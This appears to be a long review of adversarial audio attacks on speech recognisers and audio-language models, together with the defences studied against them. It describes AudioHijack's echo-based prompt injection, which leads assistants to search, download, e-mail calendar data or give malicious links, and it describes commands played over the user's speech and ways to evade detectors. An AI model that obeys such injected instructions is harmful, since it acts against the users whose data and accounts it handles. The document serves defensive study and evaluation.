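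Muting a recogniser could get hateful audio past an automatic filter, or keep a private recording from being transcribed in bulk. But a completely empty transcript is easy to notice. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) studied attacks that suppress only part of Whisper's output, which would be harder to spot.

### From transcription to translation

Attackers can also target the marker that sets whether Whisper transcribes or translates. The software controls this marker, so an attacker can't change it, but Raina and Gales (2024) found in *Controlling Whisper* that sound alone can override it. They set Whisper medium to transcribe and searched for an audio segment that made it translate instead. The method was the same as for muting, except that the search raised the probability of the English translation Whisper would have produced in translation mode.

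| Segment placed before French speech | Limit on each sample, relative to full scale | Output in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 2% | 43% |
| 0.64 seconds | 20% | 62% |
| 5.12 seconds | 200% | 98% |

The paper's main claim rests on the last row, where the test conditions favoured the attack. The loudness limit was twice the maximum that an ordinary audio file can store, so in practice there was no limit, and listeners would hear five seconds of possibly very loud noise. With the same length and loudness as the muting segment, the attack worked less than half the time. Changing the task is evidently harder than ending the transcript, perhaps because the decoder has to stay in the wrong mode for a whole sentence.

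Whisper nearly always either translated the whole recording or transcribed it in French as usual. The decoder chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, which would explain this result. After a few words of English, more English becomes the most likely continuation.

The long segment also worked on German, Russian and Korean speech. Over 95% of the output was in English, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. For Russian speech, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. The search had apparently found a sound that Whisper transcribes as an English phrase, and that phrase then caused the rest of the output to be in English.

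### One short sound for any sentence

The universal noise that Neekhara and colleagues made for DeepSpeech only caused errors, so it remained open whether one sound could produce a chosen phrase over any speech. In *GhostPrefix* (October 2026), Liu, Innuganti and Yan come much closer to showing that it can. They put a sound of about one second in front of the speech, as in the muting attack, and tested it on 13 open models from four families, including CTC models and encoder-decoders.

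Their method has three goals, each with its own prefix:

| Goal | What the recogniser writes | Result, as a file | Result, through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | The attacker's phrase, then the real speech | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| Targeted | Only the attacker's sentence | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Untargeted | Errors | WER of 118% | – |

Of the two attacks with a chosen text, the prompted version is easier because the prefix only has to produce the phrase, and the recogniser can then transcribe the speech normally. In the targeted version, the prefix also has to stop the recogniser from transcribing anything the person says afterwards. Surprisingly, the targeted version works almost as often.

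The prefix doesn't have to line up with any particular word, so it avoids the timing problem of attacks on live speech. To make it work when played aloud in a room, Liu and colleagues averaged over simulated distortions, as earlier over-the-air attacks did. They shaped it to resemble everyday noises such as notification tones, car horns or ventilation, rather than trying to make it inaudible, so people may hear it without suspecting anything.

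The attacker still needs the model's internals to compute the prefix, and the high averages come from models that anyone can download. Poisoned training is a different threat, in which the attacker alters the model rather than the audio. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet to write false transcripts whenever one particular person spoke.

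### Guessing the next words

A prefix is the same for every speaker. Noise that fits what somebody is saying should do more damage, and Chiquier and colleagues had forecast such noise from the sound alone. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, added a language model that guesses the words to come:

1. The attacker listens to the first one to four seconds of a sentence.
2. A copy of the recogniser under attack, wav2vec 2.0 large, transcribes them.
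3. Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, continues the text by up to 15 tokens.
4. A network takes the sound, the transcript and the forecast, and produces three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB.

The attack did best with one second of listening, raising the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. Xie and colleagues' own version of Chiquier's attack reached 12.2% under the same conditions. These figures can't be compared with the 80% that Chiquier and colleagues reported for DeepSpeech, because here the noise covered only three seconds of each recording.

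The best case assumes that the noise is ready the instant the listening ends. In reality the calculation takes about 0.6 seconds. Xie and colleagues also tested delays of half a second and one second, and averaging their results over the four listening times gives a more modest picture:

| What the attack uses | WER with no delay | WER with a delay of 0.5 or 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and forecast | 27.9% | 18.1% |
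| Sound, transcript and the recogniser's transcript of the coming words | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Sound only, same network | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| One fixed noise for all recordings | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 14.2% | 13.2% |

With a realistic delay, using the text as well as the sound adds only 2.5 percentage points to the sound-only attack's result. Even that gain is uncertain, because results seem to vary by several points for no obvious reason. After one second of listening, for example, the sound-only attack did better with a half-second delay (19.6%) than with none (15.2%).

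It is also doubtful that the benefit comes from foresight. If it did, knowing the coming words should work better than guessing them, but with no delay, guessing did ten points better. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from having text as an input, and that the forecast doesn't need to be accurate. PGD was probably far from the strongest attack possible, so beating it proves little. Its poor result is odd, since it had the complete recording and could tailor the noise to it.

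The noise had some effect on HuBERT, another self-supervised model, with error rates of up to 19%, but almost none on Whisper small. Xie and colleagues think this is partly because Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to make sense of a damaged stretch. Using context does not protect the model from all attacks, however. Olivier and Raj, who had full access to Whisper small, raised its error rate to 75% with noise at an SNR of 35 dB.

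### Commercial services

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers ran on their own computers, but Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services in *DUAP*. They computed one universal perturbation with Whisper small and 500 LibriSpeech clips, then added it to 150 other clips. To make the errors carry over to other recognisers, they pushed every transcript towards one fixed phrase, which worked better than raising the loss of the correct text. They counted an attempt as a success if at least half of the characters in the transcript were wrong, even if the fixed phrase didn't appear.

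The perturbation succeeded on 84% of the clips with Tencent's and Alibaba's services and on 60% with iFlytek's. It succeeded every time on Baidu's Deep Speech 2.

However, the noise was extremely loud, with five times as much energy as the speech (an SNR of −7 dB). Whisper small already gets half of the words wrong when plain white noise is as strong as the speech, so some of these successes probably come from drowning out the voice. Speech can't mask noise this much stronger than itself, although Sun and colleagues used masking to hide the noise and claim "superior imperceptibility". The resulting audio scored 1.63 on an automatic quality scale from 1 to 5. Loudness doesn't fully explain the results, because an older universal attack in the same comparison was even louder, at −10 dB, and succeeded on only 18% of the clips with Tencent and 54% with Alibaba.

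Sun and colleagues designed the same noise to fool speaker recognition, and six open models identified nearly every altered clip as one chosen person's voice. Those models had to match every clip to one of 81 known speakers. A phone that checks its owner's voice is harder to fool because it can reject a stranger.

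## What can hidden audio do to assistants built on language models?

Hidden audio can make an assistant built on a language model search the web, download a file or e-mail the user's calendar to a stranger, even if the user only asked for a summary of a recording. In laboratory tests on open models, this worked most of the time. The best-documented attack, AudioHijack, requires the weights of the target model or a closely related model, and its designers tested it only with audio files. A cruder method plays a disguised command while the user is talking. It doesn't require the model's weights and has worked on closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

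A successful attack on a speech recogniser produces wrong text, which does harm only if a person or another program acts on it. An audio-language model takes in sound directly, along with any typed text, and answers or acts on both. Developers can connect it to tools such as a search engine or an e-mail account. If a user asks for a summary of a recorded meeting, the model should only summarise the recording, but the recording can also contain instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart from the material it should summarise. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for hiding instructions in material that a model is only supposed to process.

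### How sound enters a language model

Older assistants put a speech recogniser in front of the language model, so an attacker could target the recogniser with the methods described so far. Audio-language models skip the transcript. A language model works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens, so the sound has to take the same form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, the paper that introduced AudioHijack, distinguish three designs:

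- **Continuous features:** An encoder describes each slice of sound, and a small network converts the description into an embedding.
- **Discrete tokens:** The model compares each description with a codebook, a fixed list of typical sounds, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. The language model handles these numbers like extra words in its vocabulary.
- **Hybrid:** The model uses both.

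With continuous features, an attacker can calculate gradients from the reply back to the samples, as with DeepSpeech. Tokens block this calculation for the same reason that rounding in MP3 compression does. Suppose a description is the single number 1.2 and the codebook entries are 1, 2 and 4. The nearest entry is 1, and it remains the nearest until the description passes 1.5, so the gradient is zero.

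Carlini and Wagner ignored MP3 rounding when calculating the gradient. That approach doesn't work here because the description of the sound and the embedding that replaces it are lists of different lengths. Chen and colleagues instead give every codebook entry a weight that shrinks with its distance from the description. If the weights are proportional to e^(−distance), the three entries get 62%, 34% and 5%. Moving the description from 1.2 to 1.3 changes the weights to 57%, 38% and 5%. The nearest entry is still 1, but the attacker now knows which direction leads towards 2.

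The actual method also adds random noise to the distances, so that the search samples other tokens as well. It uses the weights only to estimate the gradient, and the model itself still receives a single token for each slice. (The printed formula takes the logarithm of the negative distances, which is undefined. The usual version of this technique has no logarithm at that point.)

### An attacker who controls only the recording

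AudioHijack assumes an attacker who can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's request. Chen and colleagues describe several ways such a recording could reach an assistant. A user might upload a song or the soundtrack of a video. A participant in an online meeting could send altered sound to an assistant taking notes. Some agents running on users' own computers automatically fetch audio from web pages or chat messages, so the user may not know the file exists.

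The attacker also has the model's design and weights, which makes this a white-box attack. Many developers publish their audio-language models, so this assumption is realistic for some assistants but not all.

In AudioHijack, the attacker chooses a reply, such as an agreement to search for something, and adjusts the recording until the model is likely to give it. Once the model has written that it will search, its most likely next step is to do so. The chosen reply can also be the tool call itself. Mixing a spoken command into the recording would be simpler, but the user might hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions.

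### Preparing for an unknown request

A recording tuned to one request often fails with another, much as an attack tuned to one room fails in a different room. The remedy is to tune the recording across many requests, as one would tune the attack across many rooms. Chen and colleagues lowered each recording's average loss over 100 requests, then tested it on 100 new ones.

They also steered the model's attention, because in failed attacks the user's request drew it away from the recording. The search therefore includes a penalty:

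attention penalty = max(κ − share of attention on the recording, 0)

If κ is 10% and the recording gets 4% of the attention, the penalty is 0.06. When the recording gets more than 10%, the penalty is zero, so the search can optimize the reply and the sound quality.

In tests on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, recordings tuned to one request caused the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings tuned to many requests succeeded in more than 77% of trials. The attention penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings tuned to one request, but by only 1 to 14 points for those tuned to many, so most of the benefit came from tuning to many requests.

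### Echo instead of noise

The attacks on DeepSpeech add a separate signal to the recording, while AudioHijack applies short artificial echoes to it, with a new one for each fifth of a second. The echoes start as the measured response of a real room, and the search then adjusts them, with a penalty for moving too far from natural reverberation. Because the added sound consists of delayed copies of the recording, it gets quieter when the recording does, whereas steady noise would stand out in the pauses.

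| Perturbation added to speech | SNR | Estimated quality (PESQ, best score 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a limit on each sample | 9.9 dB | 1.18 |
| Noise with a penalty on its energy | 22.2 dB | 2.23 |
| Adjusted echoes | 29.3 dB | 3.16 |

Chen and colleagues had no listeners check the title's claim that the injection is "imperceptible"; all their evidence on sound quality comes from formulas. The 29.3 dB SNR for the echo method also leaves out part of the change, because they compared the altered recording with a copy that already had ordinary reverberation, not with the original. Someone who hears only the altered version may well take it for a recording made in a slightly echoing room, but nobody has tested this for AudioHijack.

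AudioHijack's echoes are disguised but audible, which several news reports misunderstood. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, for example, attributes the attack to frequencies that the human ear can't register. Ultrasonic attacks such as DolphinAttack use those frequencies.

### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three use discrete tokens, nine use continuous features and one uses both. The attacks aimed at six kinds of misbehaviour:

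- claiming that the audio is empty or that the model can't process it
- refusing the user's request
- stating something false
- giving the user a malicious link
- taking on a different personality
- using tools without permission

The often-quoted success rate of 79% to 96% is a range of averages for different tasks, not a range across the 13 models. Both ends come from the tests of tool use, which covered only three models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, the averages over all 13 models were 84% to 94%. The attacks worked far less often on SpeechGPT than on the other models, succeeding only 15% to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook of 1,000 sounds, which leaves the attacker few ways to change the input. The other two token-based models have more than 16,300 sounds each.

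The 13,000 trials without tools covered only 130 combinations of model and target reply, each tried with 100 requests. They are good evidence that the attack works for many requests, but weaker evidence that it works on any recording an attacker might choose.

For the tests of tool use, the models had access to a web search, a download function, a calendar and e-mail. The table shows how often the whole action succeeded when the attacker's chosen reply was in plain language:

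| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar and e-mail it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini's 59% is low because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the e-mail. A user who had only asked about a song would probably say no.

The attack also needs enough audio. With 7.5-second recordings instead of the standard 15 seconds, the success rate on Voxtral-Mini fell as low as 63% for some kinds of misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a longer clip, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute one, because the model's attention was also spread over the rest of the recording. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

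Press reports quote the lead researcher as saying the signal takes half an hour to compute. The paper's figure of 32 minutes is for a one-minute clip, computed on two data-centre graphics cards for the smallest of the 13 models. The attack in that test only had to make the model respond that it could not process the audio. A ten-minute clip took 107 minutes.

### Commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral

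Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI offer as paid services. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used recordings from 50 trials that had succeeded on their own computers.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral-Mini | Mistral's Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying that it can process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
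| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changing personality | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Using tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run models whose weights, or those of a very close version, anyone can download, and the attackers had developed their attacks on nearly the same model. Voxtral-Small is the only real test of transfer, and even it shares its audio encoder with Voxtral-Mini, on which Chen and colleagues computed the recordings. Success was lower on Voxtral-Small than on Voxtral-Mini in every row, particularly for links, where a single wrong character can ruin the result. This fits the earlier evidence that attacks transfer best between recognisers derived from the same model.

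Selecting recordings also raised the success rates. On the local copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, tool attacks succeeded about 85% of the time. If 58% of those successes carried over to Azure, a new attempt would have worked there about half the time.

According to Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026), attacks developed on open models carry over easily to commercial systems, and Rzeczpospolita makes a similar claim about closed systems. The paper by Chen and colleagues doesn't support this. They didn't test any model that has secret weights and comes from an unrelated family, and they describe transfer between model families as insufficient. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* correctly notes that the attackers needed the weights, but it opens with a scenario in which a smart speaker picks up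 a video playing in the background and gives criminals access to bank accounts. Inc. Russia likewise reports that playing ordinary media near a device is enough for an attack.

Chen and colleagues sent files to the models and report no test with a loudspeaker. They list phones and smart speakers as a subject for future work. A real room would add its own echoes to the carefully adjusted ones, which might destroy the effect.

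Another attack did work over the air. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), researchers played four seconds of adversarial noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The targets included a wake phrase followed by a harmful command. Allowing for random noise during the search raised the success rate from 70%. But this was a white-box attack, and its noise didn't have to sound like an ordinary recording, so it doesn't show that AudioHijack's disguised recordings would still work when played aloud in a room.

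Chen and colleagues informed both companies. Mistral didn't respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that the study had used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", while real applications can have further layers of protection. It said it offers developers tools and guidance for adding these layers. Microsoft described the experiment fairly, since the researchers supplied the tools themselves and attacked no finished product. However, in its published reply it mentioned no change to the model and left protection to application developers.

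### What the countermeasures achieved

The simplest countermeasure is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues explained the attack to Voxtral-Mini, with examples, and told it to ignore injected instructions. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. This is discouraging because the recordings had not been adapted to the warning. Press reports that defences lower success by only 7% seem to be based on this test, and they overlook the other two kinds of misbehaviour and the other defences.

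In another test, the model checked its own reply against the user's request. It caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless recordings. It was better at catching openly malicious replies than refusals, which can look like normal behaviour.

Two detectors compare the model's output before and after a disturbance, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks an altered recording as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector that hides some of the audio tokens scored 0.71 to 0.85. When it was set to make misses and false alarms equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%. WaveGuard, which was designed for ordinary speech recognisers, scored below 0.6, possibly because its filters don't remove the artificial echoes.

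The best detector looks for the unusual attention that the attack produces. It compares the model's attention on the recording with its attention on the user's request throughout the network. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack to steer the model's attention less strongly. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points, but the detector caught only 69% of the attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

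If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the original detector raised a false alarm on about 2% of the clean ones. That rate would be a problem in everyday use, because if one recording in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so developers who rent the model as a service would normally need the provider to run the detector.

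### Commands spoken over the user

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models without using their weights or computing a perturbation for a particular network. Their attack disguises a spoken command and plays it while the user is speaking to the assistant. Some versions use ultrasound or turn the command into noise, and others speed it up or translate it into a language the user may not understand. The command also imitates a system message so that the model will treat it as a new task.

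The researchers tested 11 models with 200 pairs of harmless and malicious requests, ten disguises and a set of simulated tools. Another language model helped judge whether the assistant had followed the malicious request.

| Model | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Followed the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 93% | 41% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Audio (preview) | 83% | 29% | 50% |
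| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 10% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 11 models. Flash-Lite had the lowest, but it also carried out fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly, so its resistance probably reflects poor understanding. A model that can pick out a user's voice on a noisy street is also better at detecting a command hidden in the noise.

Success depended even more on the disguise than on the model. Averaged over all 11 models, ultrasonic commands in the style of DolphinAttack succeeded 82% of the time, foreign-language commands 72%, and whispered commands 6%. The ultrasonic figure needs some caution, because audio files at the usual sampling rates for speech can't contain ultrasound. The models presumably received commands that a simulated microphone had already turned back into normal speech, which would skip the hardest part of the attack.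 Foreign-language commands are fully audible, so they go unnoticed only if the user ignores them or mistakes them for somebody else's conversation.

Liu and colleagues also played commands through loudspeakers. Ultrasonic commands weakened noticeably with distance, while some foreign-language commands still worked between two and five metres away. They tried selected attacks on a Doubao AI phone, a commercial phone with a built-in assistant, and informed the relevant vendors.

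Their defence separates the sound into two tracks and compares the voices. It blocks the input if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. This cut the attacks' success rate from 72% to 29% for foreign-language commands and from 82% to 34% for ultrasonic ones. The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with recorded background noise from streets, buses and parks, but this rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. An attacker who imitates the user's voice could get past it. It would probably miss AudioHijack, because that attack adds no second voice.

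### Compared with earlier hidden commands

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a person may notice | Tested through the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangled speech, 2015–16 | A loudspeaker near the device and a way to test commands | A burst of noise | Yes |
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | An ultrasonic loudspeaker, usually very close | Nothing until the device responds | Yes |
| AudioHijack, 2026 | The model's weights or a close relative's, and a way to get a file to the assistant | Possibly a slight echo | No |
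| Commands spoken over the user, 2026 | A loudspeaker nearby while the user is talking | Noise, foreign speech or nothing | Yes |

AudioHijack's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to be near the victim, and one recording can affect everyone who gives it to the same model. It also needs no wake phrase, because the user has already asked the assistant to process the file. NUIT could already attack voice assistants over the internet in 2023, according to UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*.

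The possible damage depends on the assistant's permissions. Earlier attacks could place calls, read out passcodes and unlock doors, so access to e-mail is not necessarily worse. But a language model can carry out several steps from one instruction, such as finding the calendar entries for the next few days and sending them to a stranger. With SurfingAttack, by contrast, the attacker had to hold a conversation with the phone to extract information.

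There is no good evidence that anyone has used hidden commands against real users. The OECD incident database's entry on AudioHijack, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), describes a research demonstration and names no victims. Kingsley, in the overview *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* (November 2026), found documented use of hidden sound only in advertising. Some phone apps listened for high-pitched beacons in shops and media to track what people watched and where they went. A 2017 study found 234 Android apps that did this, and beacons in 4 of 35 shops. These beacons send a code to an app designed to receive it and don't deceive a speech recogniser.

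Kingsley's overview is a personal newsletter, so it can't rule out unreported cases. Such cases would also be hard to recognise. A log might show that the assistant sent an e-mail, but the victim would need to keep the recording and have it examined to find out why.

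## Which defences have been tried, and which have held?

No known defence stops every attack on a speech recogniser, but several make attacks much harder. The best ones force the attacker to use far louder noise, or limit the attacker to causing errors instead of producing a chosen sentence. Many others failed against attackers who knew exactly how they worked. All of these defences deal with altered recordings, while defending against ultrasonic commands mainly requires changes to the microphone.

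### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

An attacker facing a detector must evade it as well as produce the target phrase. Detectors often catch attackers who don't know about them, but this is weak evidence of security, because an attacker who knows about the detector can add evasion to the loss and search for a perturbation that achieves both goals. A defence that fails against such an adaptive attack protects a system only while the defence's design stays secret.

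Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Almost all the original papers had included some adaptive attack, but the defences' designers had often reused an attack written for a different defence, or minimised a loss that didn't properly measure the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, only simpler attacks fitted to each defence, and concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

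One of the 13 was a detector for speech, the temporal-dependency test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed transcribing the first half of a recording on its own and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcription. Two of their examples show the idea:

| | Ordinary recording | Altered recording |
|---|---|---|
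| Full transcription | "then good bye said the rats and they went home" | "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" |
| First half transcribed alone | "then good bye said the raps" | "he goes cancer" |
| Same number of words from the full transcription | "then good bye said the rats" | "hey google please" |
| Words that differ | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

A detector that flags anything above 50%, for example, would accept the ordinary recording and reject the altered one. The recogniser transcribes ordinary speech much the same way whatever comes next, but the attacker has tuned the perturbation to the whole recording. The version of DeepSpeech in this test also processed recordings in both directions, so cutting off the second half changed the letter probabilities in the first half.

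The test scored 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech against Carlini and Wagner's attack, on the same scale used for the AudioHijack detectors, where guessing scores 0.5. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which introduced the Kenansville attack, called the test "light-weight, simple and highly effective" against traditional attacks.

Yang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording worked in 2% of cases, and attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed completely. Their best attack combined two losses:

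CTC loss of the whole target + CTC loss of the target's beginning, computed on the first half of the recording

This attack worked well if the attacker knew where the detector would cut:

| Cut points the attacker prepared for | Cut point the detector used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 0.61 |
| One half | Two thirds | 0.96 |
| One half | Random, from 20% to 80% | 0.89 |
| One half, two thirds, three quarters | One half | 0.67 |
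| One half, two thirds, three quarters | Random, from 20% to 80% | 0.79 |

The last row suggests that a random cut point does not make the test robust, although Yang and colleagues concluded that it did. Preparing for three cut points instead of one lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.79. An attacker can prepare for many cut points in the same way as for many rooms. According to the summary in *WaveGuard*, Tramèr's team did roughly this and fooled the detector every time, with little extra noise.

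### Comparing transcriptions before and after a change

*WaveGuard* uses the fragility of adversarial examples to detect them. It transcribes a recording, changes the sound slightly, transcribes it again and counts the single-letter edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. It divides this count by the length of the longer transcript and flags the recording as adversarial if the result exceeds a threshold.

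In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com" before filtering and "srown to withe cot gom" after. Turning one text into the other takes 10 edits, and both have 22 characters, so the difference is 10/22, or 0.45. This is above the filter's threshold of 0.32, so the detector would flag the recording. The original recording, in which somebody says "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", gave the same text before and after filtering, a difference of zero.

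The researchers tested five changes to the sound:

- **Filtering** weakens very low and very high frequencies.
- **Rounding** stores each sample with 6 bits instead of 16.
- **Downsampling** keeps only 6,000 samples a second and estimates the rest.
- **Linear predictive coding (LPC)** describes each short slice by how the vocal tract would shape a sound, discards the original sound source and replaces it with random noise.
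- **Mel inversion** keeps only the strength of 80 frequency bands in each slice and builds a new waveform from them.

Every one of them correctly sorted 98.5% to 100% of recordings as altered or clean when tested against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, against the universal perturbation by Neekhara and colleagues, which is harder to detect because it garbles the original transcript instead of replacing it with a very different one.

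For the adaptive attack, the researchers added the target's CTC loss on the changed recording to the usual loss. Both transcriptions should then match the target, and the detector has nothing to compare. The table gives the loudness of the noise at which the detector did no better than guessing:

| Change to the sound | Accuracy against the original attack | Distortion at which the adaptive attack defeated the detector |
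|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | −44 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | −37 dB |
| Downsampling | 100% | −33 dB |
| LPC | 100% | −17 dB |
| Mel inversion | 100% | −15 dB |

Without any detector, the attack needed only −45 dB, so filtering gave almost no protection. Against rounding, the score fell to 0.11, far below chance, because the altered recordings gave more consistent transcriptions than ordinary speech.

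LPC and mel inversion resisted attack much better. The attacker needed noise with about 30 times the amplitude to defeat mel inversion as to defeat the unprotected recogniser. With noise at −29 dB, the detector still sorted 95.5% of recordings correctly using mel inversion and 86% using LPC. Both methods keep little more than the features that carry speech, so the attacker has to change those features rather than exploit the fine detail of the waveform.

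These results depend on how well the attack is built. The *WaveGuard* team first calculated the gradient as if LPC changed nothing, a shortcut Carlini and Wagner had used for MP3 compression. The detector caught every one of these attacks, even when the noise was louder than the speech. The team then wrote a differentiable version of LPC, and noise at −17 dB was enough to evade the detector.

The adaptive attack may have been weaker than the best one possible, because it limited the peak of the noise and did not use masking. A distortion of −15 dB is also within the range of Carlini and Wagner's original examples, although at the loud end. But the defence takes little computation. Mel inversion took 0.6 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech itself, though the defence also needs time for a second transcription.

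### Cleaning the recording first

A detector can only reject a recording. Several defences instead try to remove the perturbation, so that the recogniser writes what the speaker said.

Simple changes to the sound are a weak defence against an attacker who knows about them. Yang and colleagues tested downsampling, rounding sample values to multiples of 256, and smoothing on DeepSpeech. Attacks adapted to these defences succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but their noise was much louder, at about −10 dB for rounding compared with −36 dB without a defence.

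Part of that increase probably came from the attack, which changed samples in steps of 256. A much smaller change can have the same effect after rounding. For example, 895 rounds to 768 and 900 rounds to 1,024, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 256. *WaveGuard* rounded four times as coarsely, and its attack needed only −37 dB.

MP3 compression discards masked sound, so it should remove much of a well-hidden perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tested it on Deep Speech 2 against an attacker who knew about the compression. The attacker still made the model output nearly the whole target sentence, but needed noise with about 13 times the energy (an SNR of 16 dB instead of 27 dB). Compression raised the WER on clean speech only from 8% to 9%.

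### Generating the speech again

Żelasko and colleagues went further and had a vocoder generate a new waveform from the strengths of the mel frequency bands. This resembles mel inversion, but the vocoder is a neural network trained on clean speech, so it tends to produce something that sounds like clean speech. They tested it on a PyTorch version of Deep Speech 2 and on a Transformer, using the masked attack by Qin and colleagues:

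| Model and defence | WER on clean speech | Under attack: WER against the true text | Under attack: WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, no defence | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Deep Speech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Deep Speech 2, vocoder and training with noise | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, with the attacker working through the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
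| Transformer, no defence | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Transformer, vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Transformer, vocoder and training with noise | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

With the vocoder and noisy training, the Transformer got five words in six right under an attack that had given the attacker almost complete control. However, Żelasko and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on Deep Speech 2, which needs less computation. There the attacker again ruined the transcription, and the defence no longer recovered the true text. The attacker still couldn't produce the chosen sentence, which is a gain for a voice assistant that acts on commands.

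Even that gain is uncertain, because the masked attack on Deep Speech 2 ran for at most 125 steps, while Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000. A longer search through the vocoder might have produced the target sentence.

Diffusion-based purification also regenerates the recording. It adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then a neural network trained to remove noise restores the speech in many small steps. An attacker who has this network can average over the random noise and try to calculate gradients through the steps, so purification needs the same adaptive test as a vocoder. That test takes a lot of computation when there are many steps, and an attack that fails for lack of computing time is weak evidence that the defence is secure.

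### Neural audio codecs

Neural audio codecs are programs trained on recordings to compress sound into very little space. They replace each slice of sound with the nearest entry in a codebook, then approximate the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. For example, if the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8 and the second contains −1, 0 and 1, the value 5.3 becomes 4 + 1 = 5. A perturbation that raises 5.3 to 5.4 has no effect because the result is still 5. Adding codebooks preserves more of the speech but also more of the perturbation.

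Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three codecs with the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacker only wanted to cause errors and at first ignored the codec. With a limit of 0.1% of full scale on each sample, the results were:

| Defence | WER, Whisper | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
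| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, another conventional format | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Neural codecs | 8.9–11.1% | 5.2–6.3% |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.3% and 3.9%, so the neural codecs removed most of the errors the attack had caused. wav2vec 2.0 did worse with MP3 or Opus than with no defence, because compression this strong caused more errors than the attack did.

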